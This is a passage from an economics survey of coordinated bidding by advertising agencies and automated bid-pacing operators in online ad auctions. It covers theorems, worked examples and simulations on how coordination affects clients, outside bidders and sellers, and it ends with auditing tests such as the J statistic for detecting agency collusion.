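The comparison depends on the return targets the clients report. A slot that should bring shop A 50 cents of sales counts as 10 cents if A's target is 500%. If the slot should bring shop B only 45 cents but B's target is 400%, it counts as 11.25 cents, and B becomes the representative. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* notes that platforms can predict advertisers' values accurately but rely on advertisers to report their targets. A client could therefore get more chances to bid by reporting a target below its real one, at the risk of receiving only that lower return.

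Coordination can raise or lower surplus. As before, it saves the representative money whenever another client's bid would have set the price. But a representative that bids above value may win many slots that cost more than they are worth. If a slot is worth 8 cents to A, the outside bid is 11 cents and A bids 12 cents, A wins the slot, pays 11 cents and loses 3 cents.

### The condition that protects every client

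Guan and colleagues compare the two effects with a single number:

Δ = E[(v₂ − d)₊ − (d − v₁)₊].

Here v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest values in the coalition, d is the outside bid, and E is the average over many auctions. The subscript + means a negative difference counts as zero. The first term is the saving from removing the second-highest client's bid, if that client would have bid its value. The second term is the loss from winning a slot when the outside bid is above the highest value.

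Theorem 3.1 concerns N clients whose values come independently from the same distribution. If Δ is zero or positive, coordination raises every client's expected surplus over T auctions by at least TΔ/N, whichever overbidding algorithm the clients use.

The proof compares independent overbidding and coordination with a third arrangement, in which all clients bid exactly their values. Independent overbidding cannot give any client more surplus than bidding at value does, because a client gains nothing by bidding above its value in a second-price auction, and the other clients' overbidding only raises its price. Under coordination, the representative gains the saving in the first term and loses at most the amount in the second. Each client has the highest value in one auction out of N on average, so its share is at least Δ/N per auction.

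Suppose there are three clients, and all values and outside bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calculation has three steps:

1. For a given v₂, the outside bid is lower with probability v₂, and the average gap is then v₂/2. The average saving is therefore v₂²/2. The square of the second-highest of three values averages 3/10, so the first term is 3/20.
2. For a given v₁, the outside bid is higher with probability 1 − v₁, and the average gap is then (1 − v₁)/2. The average loss is (1 − v₁)²/2. The square of 1 − v₁ averages 1/10, so the second term is 1/20.
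3. The difference, Δ, is 3/20 − 1/20 = 1/10.

The same steps for N clients give Δ = (N − 2)/(2(N + 2)).

| Clients | Δ | Guaranteed gain per client per auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 3/14 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0.033 |

With two clients, the theorem guarantees only that coordination will not reduce their expected surplus. The guaranteed total gain rises with each added client, but each client's share of it is largest in a group of five.

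These are averages, and a single campaign can fall short. Guan and colleagues also bound the chance that a client gets less than half of its guaranteed gain. For four clients in this market, the bound falls below 5% only after about 55,000 auctions. It is conservative, but it offers little reassurance to a client with a short campaign.

### What can happen when Δ is negative

For negative Δ, Guan and colleagues construct an overbidding algorithm that makes every client worse off under coordination after enough auctions. Each agent bids its exact value until it has bid zero once, then always bids the maximum. An independent agent never bids zero, so it keeps bidding its value. A coordinated agent soon has to bid zero so that another client can bid, and from then on it wins every slot for which it is the representative, whatever the price.

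Suppose two clients have values spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents and the outside bid is spread evenly between 5 and 10 cents. Δ is then −1.46 cents. When the clients bid independently with this algorithm, each earns an average surplus of 0.31 cents per auction. Under coordination, each soon loses 0.42 cents per auction and breaks its return-on-spend limit.

Nobody would deploy an agent that ignored its own losses like this. The example proves that no guarantee can cover every overbidding algorithm when Δ is negative, but it doesn't show that coordination would harm clients with better agents.

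### Mirror-descent bidding

A more sensible agent adjusts θ as it bids. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022) does this with mirror descent, which here means changing the logarithm of θ in small steps. The agent starts with θ = 1, bids v(1 + 1/θ), and after each auction multiplies θ by exp(−αg), where g is the surplus from that auction and α = 1/√T is the step size.

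A client with 400 auctions has α = 0.05. With values and payments in cents, its first four rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Value | θ before | Bid | Highest rival bid | Surplus | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 5 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.86 | 13.0 | 10 | −4 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.05 | 9.8 | 11 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.05 | 17.6 | 4 | 5 | 0.82 |

A cheap win lowers θ, and the agent then bids a higher multiple of value. A win at a loss raises θ and lowers the multiple. θ equals exp(−0.05 × total surplus so far), so a growing deficit raises it exponentially and brings bids down towards value. Feng and colleagues show that a plain additive adjustment, like the one in budget pacing, is too weak to enforce a return-on-spend limit.

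For a single bidder in a market whose conditions don't change, the total value provably falls short of the best achievable by an amount that grows only in proportion to √T, where T is the number of auctions. The surplus can end below zero, but by no more than 2√T log T, which is about 1,840 for 10,000 auctions with values between 0 and 1. Some versions of the method never break the limit because they build up surplus at the start, and others work with a fixed budget. All of these results are for one client bidding alone.

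### Coordination and total value

Guan and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that identical clients using mirror descent win at least as much total value in the long run under coordination as they would independently. This holds whether or not Δ is negative. Theorem 3.1, by contrast, is about surplus, which a value maximiser doesn't want for its own sake.

The proof treats the coalition as one bidder. Under coordination, the representatives' multipliers settle at the level that would suit a single client that had the coalition's highest value in every auction and faced only the outside bid. The coordinated clients therefore achieve the best result such a client could. For independent bidding, the proof uses a hypothetical client with the same values that copies the highest of the clients' actual bids. This client wins at least as much value as the independent clients do, and any deficit becomes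 negligible per auction. It cannot do better than the coordinated clients, so neither can the independent clients.

Theorem 4.2 also shows that if Δ is zero or positive, no other way of coordinating the bids wins more total value in the long run. The representative can then afford to win every auction with surplus left over. Its θ falls towards zero, its bids rise without limit, and the coalition eventually wins almost every slot for the client that values it most.

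The two shoe shops show how large the effect can be. Suppose they are now value maximisers without budgets, and their values and the outside bid are still spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents. If the shops bid independently and settle on the same multiplier, the results compare as follows:

| Average per auction | Independent bidding | Coordinated bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Bid as a multiple of value | 1.65 | rises without limit |
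| Share of slots won by the two shops together | 88% | approaches 100% |
| Total value won | 6.30 cents | 6.67 cents |
| Total payment | 6.30 cents | 5.00 cents |
| Total surplus | 0 | 1.67 cents |

The shops gain only 6% more value, but their payments fall by 21%. Outside bidders lose almost every auction, and the seller loses at least 1.30 cents per auction. Δ, which measures the gain over bidding exactly at value, is zero in this market. The shops' surplus still rises by 1.67 cents, because value maximisers bidding independently bid away the surplus they would keep by bidding at value.

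In the earlier example with a negative Δ, coordinated clients using mirror descent would settle on bidding about 1.9 times their value, with an average surplus close to zero. They could not afford to win every auction, because the outside bid averages 7.5 cents and the higher of their two values averages only 6.67 cents.

### Simulations

Guan and colleagues tested the scheme with Feng and colleagues' update rule, running each simulation 100 times. The tests with identical clients used values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ran for 4,000 auctions. The test with two non-identical clients ran for 10,000 auctions, and the rest ran for 20,000. The table gives coalition totals per auction.

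| Market | Clients | Value, independent | Value, coordinated | Surplus, independent | Surplus, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clients | 2 | 0.643 | 0.666 | −0.011 | 0.220 |
| Identical clients | 3 | 0.712 | 0.748 | −0.049 | 0.153 |
| Identical clients | 4 | 0.774 | 0.800 | −0.077 | 0.302 |
| Unlike clients | 2 | 0.715 | 0.718 | 0.049 | 0.219 |
| Unlike clients | 3 | 0.619 | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0.258 |
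| Unlike clients | 5 | 0.814 | 0.819 | −0.062 | 0.619 |
| iPinYou prices | 4 | 0.620 | 0.928 | −0.040 | 0.155 |
| iPinYou prices | 5 | 0.608 | 0.958 | −0.065 | 0.172 |

In the synthetic markets, coordination added between 0.4% and 5% to total value. The gain was small because independent bidding already came close to the maximum. For example, when four clients' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest averages 0.8, and the clients already won an average of 0.774 by bidding independently.

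Payments changed much more. Bidding independently, the four identical clients paid 0.851 per auction and got $0.91 of value per dollar spent, which broke their return-on-spend limit. Under coordination, they paid 0.498 and got $1.61 per dollar. They required only $1.00, so most of the benefit was surplus they had no further use for.

The iPinYou tests showed larger gains, of 50% and 58%, but their size depends heavily on an outside bid that Guan and colleagues invented. They pooled the winning prices from the same records that Chen and colleagues used and drew every client's value from that pool. For the outside bid, they drew another price and multiplied it by a random number between 1 and 2. Independent clients faced these inflated bids as well as each other's, which left far more room for improvement than in the synthetic markets.

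Winning prices are also a poor stand-in for advertisers' values, and the clients were identical by design because they all drew from one pool. The test therefore provides no evidence about real clients with different businesses.

### Clients that differ

When clients have different value distributions, Theorem 5.1 still guarantees that coordination raises the coalition's total surplus by at least ΔT if Δ is zero or positive. Theorem 5.2 shows that, under mirror descent, coordinated clients win at least as much total value in the long run as they would under any other arrangement. This holds if each client would make a positive average surplus by winning every auction in which it has the highest value.

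Neither theorem gives a guarantee for individual clients. Identical clients have the highest value equally often, so each can expect an equal share of any gain, but clients that differ may be chosen at very different rates.

Suppose a slot is always worth 7 cents to B and is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10 cents to A, and the outside bid is 1 cent. In one stable outcome of independent bidding, A bids 1.1 times its value and B bids twice its value, or 14 cents. B wins every auction, paying 2.2 cents when A's value is low and 11 cents when it is high. B overpays when A's value is high, but its surplus from the other auctions covers the loss. To win, A would have to pay 14 cents for a slot worth at most 10 cents to it.

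| Average over two auctions | Independent bidding | Coordinated bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Value won by A | 0 | 10 |
| Value won by B | 14 | 7 |
| Total value | 14 | 17 |
| Total payment | 13.2 | 2 |

Under coordination, B has to let A win whenever A's value is 10 cents. The total rises, as the theorems suggest, but B loses half of its volume. B's return per dollar spent rises from about $1.06 to $7, so a report that showed only returns would make B look better off.

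A retailer coordinating its own campaigns may need to consider only the total, but an agency with competing clients cannot justify doing the same. Guan and colleagues offer such an agency no protection comparable to what Hybrid Coordinated Pacing gives dissimilar profit maximisers. They suggest that the clients could share the extra surplus, but that would not help B in this example, because B already has more surplus than it can use and wants the slots that now go to A.

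## Checking whether the gains last when others respond

The gains described so far depend on clients reporting their budgets honestly and staying with the operator, on outside bidders and sellers behaving as before, and on the operator passing on what it saves. Each of these parties may have a reason to do otherwise.

### Clients that misreport their budgets

An operator usually has to rely on the budget a client reports. Chen and colleagues show in Theorem 5.2 that under Coordinated Pacing, a client cannot raise its long-run profit by under-reporting its budget, as long as the others report honestly. The result applies to a coalition whose members all have the same budget and the same value distribution.

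Theorem 5.3 covers independent pacing and is weaker. Under-reporting never raises the value a client wins, but its payments can fall by more than its value does, and then its profit rises. Chen and colleagues found such a case by experiment. The two shoe shops give another, if the outside bid is zero and each shop can really spend 1.6 cents per auction:

| Average per auction | A reports 1.6 cents | A reports 1.2 cents |
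|---|---|---|
| A's multiplier | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B's multiplier | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Value won by A | 3.33 cents | 3.00 cents |
| A's profit | 1.73 cents | 1.80 cents |
| B's profit | 1.73 cents | 2.05 cents |
| Seller's revenue | 3.20 cents | 2.80 cents |

A's lower bids let B win more often. B would then overspend, so B's agent lowers its bids too, and A pays less for the slots it still wins. The seller loses 0.4 cents per auction even though the shops have no common operator or agreement, so falling prices alone are weak evidence of coordination.

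Chen and colleagues leave open whether under-reporting benefits a client under Hybrid Coordinated Pacing. They do not consider over-reporting, because a client that over-reported might spend more than it has. That risk is smaller under the hybrid algorithm, which determines a client's chances to bid from hypothetical payments that are higher than the real ones.

Suppose the outside bid is still zero and each shop can really spend 1 cent per auction. If both report honestly, each wins slots worth 3.33 cents and pays nothing. If A claims it can spend 1.9 cents, its internal multiplier falls to zero and it becomes the representative more often. A then wins slots worth 4.00 cents and B only 2.58. A still pays nothing, so it never exposes the false report by exceeding its real budget. An operator could prevent this by making clients deposit their budgets in advance.

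Both theorems also assume the clients' values are known, so neither protects against a client that exaggerates what a click is worth to it.

### Cheating and leaving

When separate bidders form a ring, a member may agree to stand aside and then bid anyway. In a single second-price auction, this is rarely worthwhile. For example, the slot is worth 10 cents to A and 8 to B, and the outside bid is 5. If A bids 10 and B secretly bids 8, B still loses, and to win B would have to pay 10 cents for a slot worth 8.

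In a first-price auction, by contrast, A saves money only by lowering its own bid to just above 5 cents. B can then bid slightly more and make almost 3 cents. The ring needs some way to deter this, such as a threat to go back to competing. Without budgets, B would make nothing in open competition, but it averages 1.5 cents per auction if the two take turns winning at about 5 cents. Cheating therefore pays only if B expects the ring to last for fewer than two more auctions. Frequent auctions make a ring easier to hold together, as long as members find out quickly when somebody cheats.

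An operator that places every bid doesn't need to punish deviations, because no client's agent can depart from the coordinated bids. An auditor should therefore not expect to find threats or price wars.

A client can still cheat by also hiring another agency. In the example of 100 auctions where the operator always sent the higher-value client, B made only 60 cents. B could have a second agent bid 8 cents in each of A's auctions. The agent would lose every time, but A would pay 8 cents instead of 5 and run out of money after 50 auctions. B could then switch off the second agent, win the other 50 slots at 5 cents each and make 150 cents. If the operator had already protected the 50 slots B would win independently, B would have had nothing to gain from this.

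Leaving is the simpler response for a client that earns less than its benchmark profit. The benchmark assumes that all clients bid independently, which is what happens when one of two clients leaves. With three or more clients, the others can keep coordinating, and the client that left has to bid against them.

Chen and colleagues prove in an appendix that, under a mild condition on outside bids, multipliers under Coordinated Pacing settle no higher than under independent bidding, even when the clients differ. If one client leaves, the remaining clients can therefore be tougher rivals than they were before they had an operator. A client may stay with an operator that has made it worse off because leaving would be even worse. Leaving is more attractive in a first-price auction, where the remaining clients have lowered their bids and are easier to beat.

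The hybrid algorithm can also leave one client with no gain. Any extra fee would give that client a reason to leave, and in a coalition of two, its leaving would end the other client's savings.

### Outside bidders that adjust

The guarantees assume that outside bidders never react, but those with budgets are likely to be pacing as well.

Suppose a third shoe shop, C, is the only outside bidder in the same auctions. All three shops have values spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents and can spend 1 cent per auction. The table shows where their bidding settles if A and B start to coordinate, first with C's bids held fixed and then with C pacing.

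| Average per auction | All bid independently | A and B coordinate, C's bids fixed | A and B coordinate, C adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's multiplier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Profit of A and of B, each | 1.50 cents | 1.88 cents | 1.67 cents |
| C's profit | 1.50 cents | 1.00 cent | 1.14 cents |
| Seller's revenue | 3.00 cents | 2.67 cents | 3.00 cents |

Coordination lets A and B bid more, so C wins fewer slots and spends only 0.67 cents per auction. C's agent responds by raising its bids until it spends its full cent again. A and B then keep less than half the gain they would have had without C's response. The seller recovers all its lost revenue, and C bears nearly all of the loss from the coordination.

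The same figures apply to a client that leaves a coalition of three. Its benchmark is 1.50 cents, but it would earn only 1.14 cents after leaving, so an operator could give it 1.20 cents and still keep it.

C's reaction also distorts the hybrid algorithm's internal log. The log estimates what A and B would earn by bidding independently against C's current bids, which C has raised because of the coordination. The estimated baseline would be 1.31 cents instead of 1.50, so the estimated gain would be 0.36 cents instead of 0.17. To avoid overstating the gain, an auditor needs outside bids from before the coordination began.

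### Outside bidders that plan ahead

A pacing agent only reacts to its own spending, but an outsider can try to exploit how other agents learn. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos studied one strategic bidder against one learning agent, each trying to maximize value within a budget. The learning agent paces itself by bidding a multiple of its value and adjusting that multiple based on its spending.

In their worked example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each side can spend 1 per auction. If both simply pace, each bids six times its value and wins 0.33 of value per auction. The strategic bidder can do better by bidding enough to win a third of the time even when a slot is worth nothing to it, which makes the agent pay more for the slots the agent wins. The agent then cuts its multiple to about 4.8. The strategic bidder wins 0.36 of value per auction, and the agent about 0.29.

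Strategic bidders may also spend in phases. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos illustrate this with a simple game in which a player can spend an average of 0.5 per round. The player earns 1 per round with the best single strategy it can afford, but 1.33 if it uses an expensive strategy for a sixth of the rounds and a free one for the rest. If outsiders bid like this, an operator's estimate of the outside bid from one phase will be wrong in the next.

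Theorem 3.4 limits how much such a bidder can gain over one whose opponent adjusts perfectly to each phase. The strategic bidder's total value can exceed that benchmark by at most an amount proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the number of auctions, so the advantage per auction disappears in the long run. The theorem requires that the agent's nonzero values never be vanishingly small relative to the strategic bidder's. It extends to first-price auctions if the agent is compared only with other ways of pacing. The theorem does not automatically cover the agents in Chen and colleagues' model, because they adjust λ in v/(1+λ), whereas the theorem's agent adjusts its bid multiple directly.

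Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues studied a case closer to a coalition, in which one learning agent faces rivals that all collude against it and every slot is worth the same. After each auction, the agent raises or lowers its bid in proportion to the difference between its target spending rate and its payment. If it has a share s of all the bidders' money, it wins at least sT − 3√T of T auctions, whatever the others do. With a fifth of the money and 10,000 auctions, it is sure to win at least 1,700. This holds in both first-price and second-price auctions.

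A coalition therefore cannot shut out an outsider that bids this way. But the guarantee covers only the number of wins, so when some slots are worth more than others, the coalition could still take the ones the outsider most wants.

Neither paper shows what happens to the coalition's clients. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos study only two bidders, and Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the colluding bidders as one party with one budget. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether their algorithms still help every client when outsiders only pace their bids. Guan and colleagues drew the outside bids in their simulations at random. The three-shop calculation shows that some of the gain can survive, but its shops are identical, so it does not test the most important promise, that every client gains even when the clients differ.

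### Sellers that raise the reserve price

The seller lost nothing in the three-shop example once C had adjusted, because every shop spent its whole budget. The seller has more reason to respond when coordination leaves money unspent. In the earlier example with 100 auctions, letting each client keep its independent wins left 300 cents of the clients' budgets unused.

The seller can try to recover some of that money with a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. The table shows the effect of a reserve of 7 cents.

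| Arrangement | Reserve | A's profit | B's profit | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bidding | none | 100 | 150 | 650 |
| Independent wins kept | none | 250 | 150 | 500 |
| Independent bidding | 7 cents | 100 | 50 | 750 |
| Independent wins kept | 7 cents | 150 | 50 | 700 |
| Higher-value client always bids | 7 cents | 171 | 43 | 700 |

When each client keeps its independent wins, the reserve raises revenue from 500 cents to 700. B now makes 50 cents, down from 150 before anyone coordinated. A still makes 50 cents more than it did then, but the two clients' combined total falls from 250 cents to 200.

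The operator could truthfully tell B that it has lost nothing compared with independent bidding, because B would also make 50 cents bidding independently against the same reserve. Chen and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, because it compares two ways of bidding in a given market and does not cover how coordination affects the market.

B's complaint is fair only if coordination caused the reserve. In this example, a reserve of 7 cents would also have raised the seller's revenue under independent bidding, from 650 to 750. But reserves usually lose a seller some sales. Suppose the seller must set one reserve for these 100 slots and for 35 others that neither client wants, which outsiders buy for 5 cents each. Any reserve above 5 cents would lose those 35 sales.

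Under independent bidding, the seller collects 825 cents without a reserve, and the best reserve above 5 cents would bring in only 800. Under coordination, it collects 675 cents without a reserve and 700 with a reserve of 7. Coordination therefore makes the reserve worthwhile, so B's loss of 100 cents is a consequence of coordination.

*Auctions in the Online Display Advertising Chain* (Allouah and Besbes, 2017) makes, in the words of its subtitle, "a case for independent campaign management." Chen and colleagues cite it as work in which clients who gain from coordination can compensate those who lose. Here, compensation could not undo the harm from the reserve, because A gains only 50 cents while B loses 100.

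A seller can also change its reserve price over time to exploit how agents learn. Many bidding algorithms are designed for "no regret", meaning they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same competing bids. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues note that a platform can use its reserve prices to manipulate agents that run these algorithms. Stronger learning rules limit the damage for agents without budgets, but no equivalent is known for agents with budgets.

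### A change to first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the operator has to decide how far to lower the representative's bid. Suppose a slot is worth 10 cents to A, and B's bid and the outside bid are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents. Against both, A's best bid is 6.67 cents, which earns an average profit of 1.48 cents. If the operator withdraws B's bid, A's best bid falls to 5 cents and its average profit rises to 2.50 cents.

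A now beats the outside bid only half the time, instead of two-thirds. Coordination lets outsiders win more often here, whereas in the second-price examples it made them win less often. It also gives outsiders a new reason to respond, since even without a budget limit, a profit-seeking outsider can lower its bid when it expects the coalition to bid less. The seller then loses revenue from both.

A first-price rule does not protect the seller from a well-informed operator. If the operator knows that outside bids never exceed 5 cents, A can bid just over 5 cents and save as much as before. If the seller publishes a reserve of 7 cents, the operator can bid exactly that amount whenever it expects no higher outside bid.

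The hybrid algorithm would also need changes, because its representative now pays its own bid, so the operator can no longer infer the outside bid from the price. Unless the marketplace reports the highest losing bid, the operator cannot calculate the hypothetical payments that protect each client.

### Operators with interests of their own

Chen and colleagues assume an operator that simply serves its clients, and they leave its own incentives to future work. How it charges can matter as much as which algorithm it runs. In the example with 100 auctions and no reserve, two common-sense fees would reward different arrangements:

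| Operator's fee | Independent bidding | Higher-value client always bids | Independent wins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of clients' spending | 65 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 10% of clients' total profit | 25 cents | 46 cents | 40 cents |

An operator that takes a share of spending earns less when it saves its clients money, so it would rather let them bid against each other. An operator that takes a share of total profit has reason to coordinate their bids, but it earns most by always sending the higher-value client, which costs B 90 cents. The operator also has reason to favour A if A pays a higher rate or brings in more business elsewhere.

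The risk of losing B should restrain the operator, because if B left and both clients went back to independent bidding, A's profit would be 100 cents and the operator's fee would drop from 46 cents to 10. But B will leave only if it knows it could have made 150 cents instead of 60.

The operator may also keep the savings for itself. Suppose it buys A's 50 slots at 5 cents each but bills A 8 cents each, the price A would have paid under independent bidding. A makes 100 cents and B makes 150, as they would on their own, and the operator keeps the other 150. Neither client could do better by leaving, so checking that each does at least as well as under independent bidding would not reveal the markup. An auditor has to compare the clients' invoices with the prices paid in the auctions.

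Owning part of the market gives an operator another reason to depart from its clients' interests. D'Annunzio, Russo and Shekhar (2024), in *Digital Ecosystems: The Adtech Tax and Content Quality*, model an advertising intermediary that also owns a publisher. The intermediary lowers its bids for space on independent publishers' sites and keeps a larger cut of the money passing through, so lower bids don't prove that advertisers are saving money. Independent publishers then invest less in content while the intermediary's own publisher invests more, and consumers can end up better or worse off.

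Google's "Project Bernanke" may be a real case, but the court record does not establish what it did. Law Street Media's *State AGs Prevail with Preliminary Antitrust Ruling in Digital Advertising Case* describes it as a scheme to boost advertisers' bids on Google's ad exchange. A group of US states led by Texas included it in an antitrust suit, and in September 2022 a federal court in New York found that the allegations about it helped make a monopolisation claim plausible.

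That ruling decided a motion to dismiss, as the court confirmed in *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (S.D.N.Y., 2025). At that stage, a judge asks whether the claims would succeed if the alleged facts were true, without deciding whether they are. In a later brief, the State of Texas (2024) and the other plaintiffs argued that the project also broke state laws against deceptive trade practices. In July 2025, a judge postponed the Texas jury trial until a final judgment in a similar federal case in Virginia, according to Law360's *The State Of Texas, et al V Google, LLC*. These records show what the states alleged, but not whether Google coordinated its clients' bids or who kept any savings.

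## Testing bid data for coordination by an advertising agency

In the algorithms of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues, the operator makes one positive bid per auction, for the client it chose as representative. A complete record of bids would therefore never contain positive bids from two of its clients in the same auction, and no client's bid would set the price another client pays.

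An operator can easily disguise the missing bids. In an auction meant for client A, it can bid 1 cent for client B, which will rarely affect the price. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) describes the same trick in construction cartels, where the lowest bid wins and members who have agreed to lose submit high "phony" bids. Prices are harder to fake, because A would have to pay the higher price set by B's bid.

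The price check needs little data when there are few bidders. Suppose A, B and one outsider bid independently, with the same distribution of bids. B's bid should set the price in half of A's wins, and the chance that it never does so in 20 wins is about one in a million. With nine such outsiders, B's bid should set the price in only a tenth of A's wins. The chance that it never does so in 20 wins rises to 12%, so the auditor would need a longer record.

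A seller that receives every client's bid can do this check. An outsider usually can't, since a rival advertiser knows only its own bids and results, and a client of the agency sees only its own wins and invoices. Even the seller may lack the data if the agency's software holds an internal auction and passes on a single bid, as many demand-side platforms do. Two clients may also have innocent reasons for not bidding against each other, such as wanting different audiences or running out of money at different times of day. An auditor can rule out these reasons only with the operator's log of which clients were eligible for each slot and what the slot was worth to them.

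The pattern is also specific to auctions for a single slot. A search page has several ad positions, so two clients of one agency can both win. The agency may then do better by lowering a client's bid than by withdrawing it, and a bid that is too low is harder to detect than a missing one.

### The generalised second-price auction

Search engines have mostly sold these positions through generalised second-price auctions. The highest bidder gets the top position, the next-highest gets the position below, and so on. For each click, a winner pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it.

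Bidding full value is not always best, unlike in an ordinary second-price auction. Suppose two positions bring 10 and 9 clicks, an advertiser values a click at 5 cents, and its rivals bid 4 cents and 1 cent. Bidding 5 cents wins the top position at 4 cents per click, for a profit of 10 cents, while bidding 3 cents wins the lower position at 1 cent per click, for a profit of 36 cents.

The auction has many equilibria. The competitive benchmark in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2019) is the equilibrium economists use most often, which also matches the advice in a Google tutorial for advertisers. In this equilibrium, each advertiser below the top position bids the amount that would make it indifferent between keeping its position and moving up one position at a price equal to its own bid.

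In the main example, four positions bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and five advertisers, A, X, B, Y and Z, value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cents respectively. Z gets no position and bids its value, 1 cent. Y has the fourth position and pays Z's bid, so it makes 1 cent on each of 2 clicks. The third position has 5 clicks, so Y would make the same 2 cents there at a price of 1.6 cents per click, and it bids 1.6. The same reasoning gives bids of 2.3 cents for B and 3.15 cents for X. A can bid anything higher, since no one pays A's bid.

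### How an agency lowers prices

Suppose one agency bids for A and B, while X, Y and Z remain independent. B's bid doesn't directly affect what A pays, because X is ranked between them. The agency can still help A by lowering B's bid, because X will respond.

If B bids 1.8 cents instead of 2.3, X pays less for the second position and makes 22 cents there instead of 17. The top position then becomes less attractive to X, so X lowers its bid from 3.15 cents to 2.9. A pays the amount X bids, so A's price falls too.

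Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta distinguish forms of coordination by how cautious the agency is. A cautious agency bids for B as if B were an independent advertiser with a value lower than its true one. The pretended value can't be below Y's 2 cents, because B would then have no reason to be ranked above Y. A pretended value of exactly 2 cents gives the bid of 1.8 cents. A bolder agency bids just enough to keep B above Y, which is slightly more than 1.6 cents. The table shows the results, with profits and revenue in cents.

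| | Competition | Cautious agency | Bolder agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's bid | 3.15 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| B's bid | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Profit of A (client) | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| Profit of X (independent) | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| Profit of B (client) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Seller's revenue | 96 | 86 | 82 |

The seller bears the whole cost, but half the benefit goes to X, which isn't a client of the agency. B gains nothing from having its bid lowered, because it keeps the same position at the same price.

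B doesn't lose anything either, as the theory requires. A client stays only if it earns at least what it would by leaving, given how everyone else, including the agency's remaining clients, would then bid. This can be more than it would earn under full competition. In another example from the paper, an agency with three clients could raise their combined profit from 650 to 655 by moving one of them down a position. That client would make 145, which is more than the 141 it would make if everyone bid independently. But it could make 150 by leaving, because the other two would keep coordinating, which would lower its price too. In the earlier example with three pacing shops, however, a client that left faced tougher rivals. Whether leaving is a real threat to the agency therefore depends on the auction.

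### Comparison with the VCG auction

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which Facebook adopted, sells the same positions under a different payment rule. Each winner pays the value that the advertisers below it lose because it is there. If A weren't there, each advertiser below would move up one position. X would gain 10 clicks worth 4 cents each, B 5 clicks worth 3 cents each, Y 3 clicks worth 2 cents each and Z 2 clicks worth 1 cent each. A therefore pays 40 + 15 + 6 + 2 = 63 cents, the same as in the generalised second-price auction, where it pays 3.15 cents for each of its 20 clicks.

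In a VCG auction without an agency, advertisers do best by bidding their values, and revenue is again 96 cents. When one agency represents A and B, it lowers B's bid from 3 cents to just over 2, and revenue drops to 86 cents, as with the cautious agency above. Independent advertisers don't change their bids, because bidding their values is still best for them.

The VCG auction withstands coordination by an agency better than the generalised second-price auction does, although economists generally regard VCG as highly vulnerable to collusion. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta prove that if the agency leaves the advertisers in order of value, the generalised second-price auction never earns the seller more than the VCG auction, and sometimes earns less. With the bolder agency, for example, it earns 82 cents instead of 86. An agency in a generalised second-price auction may even gain by changing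 the order, so that a position goes to an advertiser that values it less.

Competition between agencies doesn't reliably solve the problem. If two agencies have lower-ranked clients who are next to each other when ranked by value, there may be no stable set of bids. The bids could then cycle, which an auditor might mistake for unstable software.

The whole analysis assumes that advertisers know each other's values and have no budget limits. It also assumes that the agency maximises its clients' combined profit and takes no cut of the savings.

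### The J statistic

An auditor can't recognise the cautious agency from one auction, because an independent advertiser with a value of 2 cents would also bid B's 1.8 cents, and the auditor doesn't know B's value. *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that uses many auctions for the same search term, or keyword.

For the example, their test statistic is

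J = (b_B x₂ − b_Y x₃)/(x₂ − x₃) − (b_Y x₃ − b_Z x₄)/(x₃ − x₄),

where b is an advertiser's bid and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are the clicks at the second, third and fourth positions. The first fraction is the value per click that would lead an independent advertiser to bid what B bids. The other fraction is the same calculation for Y. J is therefore the value implied by B's bid minus the value implied by the bid of the advertiser just below.

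| | Competition | Cautious agency | Bolder agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value implied by B's bid | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Value implied by Y's bid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| J | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

Independent advertisers rank in order of value, so J can't be negative under competition. The bolder agency makes J negative because B ranks above Y even though B's bid implies a lower value than Y's.

The test uses quality scores to tell the cautious agency from competition. The search engine multiplies each bid by its ad's quality score before ranking the bids, and J is calculated from the multiplied bids. The scores change almost in real time, while values and click rates change more slowly. When the scores change, J fluctuates above zero if B bids independently, whereas a cautious agency keeps adjusting B's bid so that J stays at zero.

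Advertisers don't know their current scores exactly, and their errors make this difference harder to detect. In the five-bidder example, if B believes its score is 5% higher than it really is, J falls by about 0.2. That is small compared with the gap of 1 between competition and the cautious agency, but it is half the gap between the cautious agency and the bolder one. Decarolis and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions and found that with errors of about 5%, the distributions of J for the three kinds of bidding overlapped but were still recognisable, while with errors of about 10% they were harder to tell apart. Earlier studies of search auctions found that errors averaging 5% were typically enough to reconcile real bids with the competitive theory.

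### Results for 71 keywords

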